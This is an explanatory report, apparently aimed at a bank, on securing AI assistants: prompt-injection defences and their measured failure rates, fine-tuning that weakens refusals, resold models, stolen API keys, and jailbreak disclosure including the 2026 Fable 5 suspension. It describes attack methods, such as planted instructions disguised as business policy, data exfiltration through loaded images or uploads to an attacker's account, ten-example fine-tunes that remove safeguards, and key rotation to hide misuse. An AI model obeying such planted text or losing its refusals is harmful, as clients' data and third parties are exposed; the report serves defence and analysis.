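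The test was harsher than most real attacks in some ways. Google switched off the defences outside the model, and the agents could see how the model reacted to each attempt. Someone who emails the bank normally doesn't get that feedback. But an attacker can open an account, practise on the same model and send the bank only the text that worked. The attacker would have to guess the bank's instructions, which would make success less likely. In the public competition, however, attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

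*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap for agents that browse the web. Fixed attacks worked on at most 4% of 1,024 tasks. With up to 64 tries at each task, attackers succeeded on 31% of them against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other agents. They corrupted an agent's answer much more often than they made it change something (41% of cases compared with 8% for Sonnet 5). This is a problem for a bank whose assistant only writes drafts, because a false account number in a letter is a corrupted answer.

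Figures from different tests are hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common test in which Gray Swan replays 85 recorded agent tasks and an attacking model called Shade inserts the planted text. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so another developer's model might look better partly because Shade wasn't trained against it. The scoring method also affects the results. In *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Before relying on a developer's score, the bank should ask how many tries the attacker had and which model wrote the attacks.

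### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate classifier that checks for planted instructions before the model reads them. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and their attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The attacking software had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually doesn't, but human attackers also succeeded hundreds of times.

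The successful injections were hard to tell from ordinary business messages. One was a note about a company policy that required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to stop that note would also stop many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and block careless attacks.

Willison is more sceptical and considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure. An attacker can keep trying, as with jailbreaks, so this view seems right for a bank that anyone can email.

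A check on the agent's actions may work better than a check on what it reads. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack it in 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison, who reports the test, would like to see independent confirmation. He suggests that auto mode might miss an attack in which a software package includes instructions to run a second, malicious package as a normal part of testing, because each command would look like routine programming work.

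### Limiting what an agent can do

The last approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limits the damage. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts the requests that ChatGPT can make to outside websites. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data out. Willison likes the design because fixed rules block the requests, rather than a second model that could also be fooled. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings do not give robust protection.

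CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further. It keeps outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. For the loan officer's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads her request but none of the client's documents. It writes a short program that finds the loan agreement and last year's emails, summarises them and puts the summary in a draft.
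2. A second model reads the documents and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot search for anything or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy. The bank might allow text from one client's file to go only to addresses on record for that client.

A planted instruction in step 2 cannot add a new action, because the program was complete before anyone opened the document. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the policy check also covers attacks that leave the plan unchanged but try to change a recipient's address.

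In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL protects systems in which several agents share the work. Averaged across five models, fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent correctly treated a document as untrusted but then pasted part of it into a request to another agent, which took the whole request as a trusted instruction. The team built a version that passes such text through a separate channel, and no attack succeeded against it.

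Models varied widely around this average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These were fixed attacks, though, and in *BrowseSafe++* attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 65% of tasks. CaMeL should protect better against an adaptive attacker, because the planning model doesn't see the document, however it is worded.

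CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before the documents' contents are available, so it performs poorly when the next step depends on them. Planning is easy for a request like "Summarise this agreement" but almost impossible for "Do whatever the client asks in this email", which is also the request that an attacker would most like the officer to make.

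CaMeL also cannot check whether a summary is true. A planted instruction could still make the second model write the wrong repayment date, and the program would put that date in the draft as planned.

The table brings these results together. The tests differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Who can install it | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
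| Training: MetaSecAlign | Developer | 2% | 96% |
| Training: Gemini 4 Argon | Developer | Under 1% | 34% of scenarios within 320 tries |
| Four filters | Developer, cloud provider or customer | No common figure | 71% to over 90% |
| CaMeL on each agent | Whoever builds the application | 0.2% | Not tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues |

Customers can also try simple measures themselves, such as marking outsiders' text as data or repeating the user's request after it. Nasr and colleagues found that as few as 1% of fixed attacks got past these measures, but more than 95% of adaptive ones did.

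### The dispute over who must fix it

Vendors often treat prompt injection as the customer's risk. AWS makes customers responsible for preventing it. A Security Boulevard article says that when its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs, either putting injection outside the scope of their security programmes or classing it as user error. The article names no vendors and gives no count, but other cases fit its description. Google lists data theft through injected instructions as a known issue in its Antigravity coding tool, so researchers who report it get no reward, although Google says it is working on a fix.

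The vendors' case has some merit because a developer doesn't know which tools a customer will connect, and an email reader that is safe alone can become dangerous when combined with a web browser that is also safe alone. Willison, a critic of the vendors on this subject, agrees that they cannot protect people who combine tools themselves.

Critics reply that vendors sell these combinations ready-made. Security Boulevard says the vendors' position may be technically defensible but is untenable once AI is part of browsers and office software. In EchoLeak, Microsoft supplied the email, the search, the assistant and the window that loaded the picture. If that risk were assigned to the customer, the customer would be responsible for a product it could not inspect or change.

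In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, sets out the agency's view that prompt injection may never go away completely. He therefore advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains after every defence, distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

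Both sides can use this argument. If nobody can make a model immune to prompt injection, it makes little sense to call every successful injection a defect. But a vendor that knows its model is easy to fool has more reason to secure everything around it. Willison's long list of incidents supports the second point. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left, and they could have closed many of those routes before release.

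If responsibility for a failure belongs to whoever can change the part that failed, the developer is responsible for the ways data can leave through its product's built-in features, and the customer is responsible for any it adds and for how much data the agent can access. For the lending assistant, most of the work therefore falls to the bank, which wrote the application and chose how it displays drafts. The developer should also publish test results against strong adaptive attackers, because customers need to know how often an agent fails to decide how much to restrict it.

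### Rules for the bank's assistant

The bank can decide in advance which actions to allow, which require the loan officer's confirmation, and which to forbid. Ordinary software should enforce these rules so that they hold even when a prompt injection succeeds. The table includes some actions the assistant cannot take today but staff will probably ask for.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
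| Search the current client's files | Allow | The search already applies the officer's permissions |
| Write a draft as plain text | Allow | Plain text cannot load pictures |
| Put an account number or repayment date in a draft | Allow, if software copies it from the loan system | A planted instruction could change a figure that the model writes |
| Send a draft to the client's address on record | Confirm | The officer can check the content and the attachments |
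| Send anything to a new address | Forbid | She can do this herself in her normal email program |
| Open web pages or load outside pictures | Forbid | This is the route that EchoLeak used |
| Search a second client's files in the same conversation | Forbid | The first client's emails could contain instructions |
| Change the terms of a loan | Forbid | One mistake could cost more than the assistant saves |

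Seemingly harmless actions can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking, and Willison reports that those emails could contain external images, so opening one could leak data. A list of approved websites can also fail to prevent leaks. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, and researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. If the bank approves an Amazon storage address, it should approve only its own account at that address.

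Asking a person for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than most people assume. Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with Claude Code and replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Loan officers reading letters to people they know might do better than programmers who approve dozens of commands a day, but the bank should still keep confirmations rare. The screen should show the recipient and attachments first, and it should let the officer open the documents behind each statement in the letter, as OpenAI recommends for summaries.

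The confirmation also has to come from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The research showed that another browser extension could fake the user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's email. The bank could avoid this by having its own server request approval in a separate window, or by requiring a fingerprint for the riskiest actions.

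For everything else, David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. While the assistant is working on a borrower's email, it should be able to use only what the bank would show that borrower. An attacker who planted an instruction in the email could then steal very little, because the borrower is entitled to see nearly everything the assistant can use. The rule is less convenient when a file mixes documents from several firms. In that case, the bank could have a model without tools read the documents first and pass on only particular facts, such as dates and amounts.

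The bank should test these rules with harmless instructions, as Kurakin and colleagues tested their models. It could plant a line in an invented client's file asking the assistant to add an odd phrase to the draft or to search for a second invented client. If the phrase appears, the model is following instructions in documents. If the search for the second client goes through, the bank's own controls have failed, which is more serious because the bank can fix those controls. The team should try several hundred wordings, have another AI model write some of them, and repeat the test whenever the model or the application changes.

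Logs can reveal an attack before it succeeds, because an attacker usually needs several tries. David C advises recording failed actions as well as successful ones. One blocked attempt to open a web page means little, but three in a week, all after the assistant had read emails from the same borrower, would justify a closer look at those emails.

Even a small remaining risk may be too much for unpublished takeover plans. The bank could block the assistant used for that work from accessing outsiders' emails, and have the deal team manually copy in the few passages it needs.

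## Fine-tuned models, resold models and stolen credentials

So far the bank has used Claude as Anthropic trained it, through its own account and for its own staff. Duties become harder to assign if the bank trains a model further on its own data or uses one through another company's product, or if a thief takes over its account.

### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's examples, usually to teach it a style or a narrow task. The bank might fine-tune a small model on a few thousand of its past letters so that new drafts match the bank's style. The same training can change how the model responds to requests unrelated to letters, including harmful requests.

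In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. This took ten examples and cost about $0.20, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, and the model then helped with many kinds of harm that the examples had not covered. Stanford HAI adds that common, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards to some extent, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

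Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured such accidents in the most detail, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on only ordinary data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

The table covers the versions they made with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to a model without changing its original weights (the numbers it learned in training).

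| Model | Complied before | Versions with weakened refusals | Complied in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
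| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |

Retraining all of a model's weights did more damage. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with between 53.5% and 84.4% of harmful requests.

General collections of instructions with helpful answers caused most of the loss. Training on one of them, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions usually made little difference, although the maths problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. The bank's letters are probably closer to Alpaca, since each one gives somebody a helpful reply. Training on fewer examples would not necessarily be safe. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, a typical model's compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 200 examples.

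Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause, using linear probes like the ones in Anthropic's classifiers. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals. The fine-tuned models apparently still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it led to a refusal less often.

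That is fairly good news for anyone trying to repair such a model. Reusing a probe after fine-tuning is riskier, because with its original threshold the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the later position and at most 3% at the earlier one. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

Medical fine-tunes also vary in safety, so a hospital can't infer much from the word "medical" on a model's label. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, reports that Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.7% to 26.9% after fine-tuning, while a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B got only slightly worse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models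 it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the developer or cloud provider trains and runs the model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that these providers do not repeat the original, expensive safety training afterwards, so they are assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests. They can at least test the fine-tuned model to see whether it does.

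Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes two checks. Before training, software screens the customer's examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from these evaluations. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark, and advises customers to run their own tests as well.

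Screening the examples does little to prevent accidental loss, because the examples that cause it are harmless. It can also hinder legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) complained that Microsoft's service had rejected violent text that a customer needed to train a classifier.

The test after training is more useful because it measures the model itself, but its results can vary. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. The customer was told that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Attackers have also defeated hosted services' checks, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

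Fewer customers will have even these checks in future. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI also scheduled Evals, a product customers could use to test their models, to shut down on 30 November. Some of these customers will presumably move to models whose weights they can download.

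A company that downloads a model's weights can train and run it on its own machines. Its data stays in-house, which is an advantage for a bank, but the developer cannot inspect the training examples, retest the resulting model or withdraw it. Many companies will not do the training themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 published variants of just four small models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and warns that organisations may reuse such variants without repeating the original safety training. Some of the variants it tested had been deliberately trained to stop refusing. Microsoft (2026) showed that further training could remove the safeguards of all 15 open-weight language models it tried, and it recommends safety tests whenever a team adapts a model.

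| | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training data | The customer and the service's software | The customer |
| Who can screen it | The service and the customer | The customer |
| Who can test refusals before release | The service and the customer | The customer |
| Who can put safety classifiers around the model | The service or the customer | The customer |
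| Who can block a bad version | The service or the customer | The customer, on its own machines |

### Who has to retest

Whoever changes a model's weights should be responsible for retesting it, because nobody else knows the weights have changed. A hosted service should also be responsible for the test it uses to decide whether to release the model. If a hospital buys a medical model from a firm that fine-tuned it, the firm should supply test results for that exact version, and the hospital should confirm them with a shorter test of its own.

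The exact version matters because repeat training runs can produce models that differ in safety. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same data and changed only the random starting conditions, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 saved versions of two models, reported the same problem a year earlier. If the bank tests a model in March and retrains it in April with the same settings, it has to test it again.

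A handful of questions won't do. Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's compliance from 1% to 11%, and the bank tried 20 harmful requests. The chance that the model would refuse all 20, if the results were independent, is

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10,

so a bad model would look perfect about one time in ten. With 100 requests, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The bank should give the same requests to the original model and compare the two rates, since some models, such as Ministral-8B, comply fairly often to begin with.

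The clearest sign of failure is that the new model answers a plain harmful request that the original model refuses. A missing safety section in a downloaded model's documentation is a weaker sign, but it is still a reason to test the model before doing anything else.

Fine-tuning brings a separate risk for client data. A model can repeat passages from its training examples, and the permission check on document search does not apply to anything in the weights. The bank should mask client details in the letters before training, then test the finished model by giving it the opening lines of some real letters and checking whether it completes them with a client's details. The bank is responsible for this test even on a hosted service, because only the bank knows which details are confidential.

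### How retention terms reach a customer's customers

A law firm can use Claude every day without a contract with Anthropic. Harvey, for example, builds a legal assistant on several developers' models and sells it to law firms. The firm's client is then two companies away from the developer, and may not know that Harvey or the developer is involved.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 with its 30-day retention rule, Harvey could not offer the model on its usual terms. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026), dated the day of the release, put Fable 5 in a new category for models that handle data differently. It told law firms that the model came without zero retention or HIPAA compliance, that people might review flagged text, and that storage and processing took place in the United States. Each firm's administrator could decide whether to allow it. The page also said that Anthropic would not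 train Claude on the text but might improve its safety systems using reviewers' verdicts on whether flags were correct.

This is a good way to pass terms on, because the firm can see what changes before it agrees. But a copy of someone else's terms goes out of date. A firm that relied on Harvey's June page in December would be counting on reviewers' tools to prevent copying, a safeguard Anthropic no longer publicly describes. The page also omits the temporary zero-retention option, because Anthropic announced it later.

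Cursor, a coding tool, handled the same rule similarly. A customer, rohlandj, asked on the company's forum whether enabling Fable 5 would affect requests to other models (*Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*). Cursor replied that it would not. It said retention applied only to requests sent to Fable 5, and an administrator had to accept it first.

Cursor's privacy mode did not affect the 30-day rule, because Anthropic sets that rule and the mode controls what Cursor and its suppliers do with code. The rule also applied to customers who used their own API key (the code that identifies a paying account), which might surprise a company that brought its own key to have a direct agreement with the developer.

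The scope of the rule therefore depends on the product. On Anthropic's platform, giving a workspace access to Fable removes zero retention from the whole workspace, but in Cursor, other models keep their usual terms. A company that uses both products should write down the rule for each.

The product's maker should tell customers each model's terms on a dated page and notify them before anything changes. It should leave any model with longer retention turned off until an administrator accepts it. The developer should warn product makers before it changes its terms, since their customers won't see the developer's announcements. The law firm remains responsible for its promises to clients, so it has to check those promises before its administrator turns on the model.

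This may have failed if the product maker's page and the developer's page describe different protections, or if usage records show requests going to a model that no administrator approved. The second could happen without anyone breaking a rule if the product chooses models automatically.

### Identifying one abuser among thousands of users

Resale also makes misuse harder to trace. Suppose a legal product has 10,000 users who together send 200,000 requests a day through one developer account. One user tries to jailbreak the model 40 times in a day, and the classifiers flag every attempt. If the classifiers also wrongly flag 0.05% of ordinary requests, they produce about 100 false flags that day.

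The developer sees 140 flags from one account and cannot tell that 40 came from the same person. It could ignore the flags, or restrict the product and cut off 9,999 people who did nothing wrong. If each request carried a safety identifier, OpenAI's optional code for each user, the developer would see about 100 codes with about one flag each and one code with 40. It could then block that code or ask the product's maker to deal with the person.

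For visitors who have not signed in, OpenAI lets the product send a session identifier instead. Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a product that adds live voice has to send the same identifier there separately. If its programmers forget, someone whose typed requests have drawn attention can switch to voice and start with no history.

Hashing an email address, as OpenAI advises, gives limited protection by itself, because anyone who can guess the address can hash it and compare the results. The product's maker can prevent this by including a secret value in the hash, and each user will still have a stable code.

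The codes are only as reliable as the sign-up process, because an abuser who can quickly open a new account gets a new code with it. OpenAI suggests requiring users to log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. A dishonest product maker could also spread one person's misuse across many invented codes, so the developer still has to monitor the product maker's whole account.

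In a workable division, the product's maker assigns the codes, keeps the list that links them to people and acts on reports within an agreed time. The developer should restrict the individual first, and restrict the whole product only if the maker does not respond or the danger is severe. If the individual works for a law firm, the firm has to find out what happened, because the developer has only a code and a pattern of requests. If flags arrive without a code, or with codes that match nobody on the list, either the system has failed or the requests did not come from the product.

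### Attacks through a customer's account

Anyone who copies an API key can use the model as if they were the customer. According to Anthropic, the thief gains loot, compute and cover, meaning they can resell the key, run the model at the victim's expense, and make their activity look like the victim's.

A threat report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 describes an operation that used AI agents and stolen credentials against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, two of whom are undergraduates. The group saved its target lists, standing instructions, and stolen passwords and keys between sessions, so each session could continue from where the last had stopped. It took student data in bulk from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses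 from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Those credentials gave the group access to the victims' systems. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group, but does not say that the group reached Claude through a stolen customer account. No single company had all the evidence. A victim's records might show only a successful login with a valid password. Anthropic had records of what the agents did, but no list of who was entitled to log in at each victim.

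Other attackers in the report did use stolen Claude keys. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, using only keys that companies had left exposed in public software packages. The activist rotated among the keys, so the campaign's traffic mixed with that of the keys' owners. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers had taken AI keys from their targets' software vendors.

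Prompt injection can also expose keys. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The attacker used the keys to continue the attack and later tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

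Some thieves pose as resellers. One group sold supposedly cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials. Anthropic advises companies to buy access only through authorised channels. A bank should worry about any discount that depends on sending client data through an unknown company, even if that company is honest.

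### Why each side has half the evidence

A thief with the bank's API key can send requests straight to the model without using the bank's application, so the requests never appear in the application's logs. The company running the model receives every request but cannot easily tell which ones the bank meant to send.

| Evidence | Customer | Company running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs and people should be using the key | Has it | Does not have it |
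| Where each request came from | Has it only for its own application | Has it for every request |
| What the thief asked | Not in its application's logs | Has it only if it stores the text |
| Similar activity on other customers' keys | Does not have it | Can look for it |
| Whether someone authorised a security test | Has it | Does not have it |

For the lending assistant, the thief would steal credentials for the bank's Amazon account, and AWS would receive the requests. Under plain zero retention, nobody would keep the thief's prompts, but EFS should fix this by storing them in the bank's own cloud account.

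Rotating among stolen keys makes the misuse harder for each owner to notice. If an attacker spread 3,000 requests a day over 20 keys, each with a different owner, each owner's traffic would rise by 150 requests. For a bank that sends 10,000 a day, that would be a 1.5% increase, well within the normal variation between a Monday and a Friday.

The bank can find those 150 by comparing the number of requests its application recorded sending with each key to the number in the provider's usage records. After allowing for automatic retries, the two should match every day. The comparison needs no client data and no judgement about whether a prompt looks suspicious. It works only if each application has its own key, because a key that six teams share has no single log to compare.

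Other signs include requests that come from an unfamiliar network, arrive when the application is normally idle, use a model the bank never chose, or lack safety identifiers. A programmer working late could cause the first two, so someone at the bank has to check before assuming theft.

### Who should guard the key and watch its use

The customer should be responsible for storing its keys securely. Anthropic says every key in these cases came from customers' environments and that the attackers never compromised its own systems. It lists public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots among the places where customers expose keys by mistake, and advises companies to treat AI keys as seriously as any credential for a live system. The bank should therefore keep keys out of its code, give each vendor a separate key with a spending limit, and name the person who can revoke it at night. If a vendor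 loses its key, the bank can revoke that key without stopping the lending assistant.

The provider should be responsible for detecting unusual use, since only it sees every request and can compare customers. It should be able to suspend one key without closing the whole account, and it should send the key's owner the times, network addresses and request counts, none of which reveal a prompt. OpenAI tells customers to revoke a compromised key promptly, but a customer can do that only once it knows which key the thief has.

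When a customer carelessly leaks its key, the provider may share the blame for what follows. A company that publishes its key in a mobile app has made the theft possible. But if an attacker then uses stolen keys for a month, the provider has had a month of requests to examine, while the owner may have seen only a slightly larger bill. Anthropic says it notified victims in the ShinyHunters case but doesn't say how soon, so outsiders cannot judge which side was slow. A contract could assign responsibility in advance. The customer would bear losses until the provider had good reason to suspect theft, and the provider would bear any further losses if it failed to warn the customer within an agreed number of hours.

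## Responding to a jailbreak or a data breach

A thief with a customer's API key might use it both to get help with malware and to copy files stored in the account. The developer would treat the malware requests as misuse of its model, and the customer would treat the copying as a breach of its clients' data. Each would start its own procedure, with different people to tell and different deadlines.

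| | Jailbreak | Data breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually detects it | The developer or cloud provider, through classifiers and monitoring; outside researchers | The customer, a supplier, or a client who complains |
| Who must hear about it | EU authorities, if it causes a serious incident; otherwise this depends mostly on promises and custom | The controller, then the data protection regulator, and sometimes the people affected |
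| How soon | No general deadline if nobody has come to harm | Normally 72 hours for the regulator |
| Who repairs it | The developer | Whoever controls the part that failed, often the customer |
| Who can stop the service | The developer, the cloud provider or, as in June 2026, a government | The customer or its suppliers; a regulator, by banning the processing |

### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak needs to tell the developer's safety team without revealing it to people who would misuse it. For cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. The weapons bounty, with its secrecy agreement, accepts only researchers who apply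 first, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a researcher who won't sign has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form in January 2026 for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Other developers offer less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let people describe a technique. It argues that a disclosure programme is poorly suited to the long-term work of fixing jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

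Secrecy does more damage when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. The bounty agreements don't make clear whether a researcher who has told one developer may warn the others. The two authors would prefer an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once, allow limited time for a fix and then let the finder publish. It would also report how long each developer takes to fix its models, and a bank could use that information when choosing a developer. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports into the CERT process, but developers can choose whether to respond.

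In June, Anthropic promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify government officials of significant jailbreaks. The promises do not mention customers. A bank that knew of a jailbreak could switch off its assistant's riskier functions until Anthropic repaired the classifier, which seems a good reason to require customer notice in the contract.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

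Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June 2026, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

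On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. An export control order followed at 5:21 pm Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended access for everyone.

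The government almost certainly gave the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent it, and Bloomberg later published the letter. In it, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The department cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which relied on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic says it heard about the jailbreak only verbally.

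The evidence behind the order is much harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Jassy's call could still have prompted that evaluation. Kessler said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Distrust may therefore have mattered as much as the technical finding.

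Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that Fable had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, although every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code. More than 80 security specialists publicly supported Anthropic. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether other models had the same capability and what would have to happen before access returned.

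The legal basis was doubtful too. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to claim that Anthropic has released the technology to them. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

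The government restored some trusted organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June (Fortune, 2026) and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained its new classifier by then, and Fable returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", in a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. A European bank should ask whether Anthropic could report a flag on the bank's own account, and what details it would pass on.

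### What customers lost and how to prepare

Customers had little time to react. Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable repeatedly, and the calls stopped working at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. In Frankfurt that was 3:59 am on Saturday. The outage lasted about two and a half weeks on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible.

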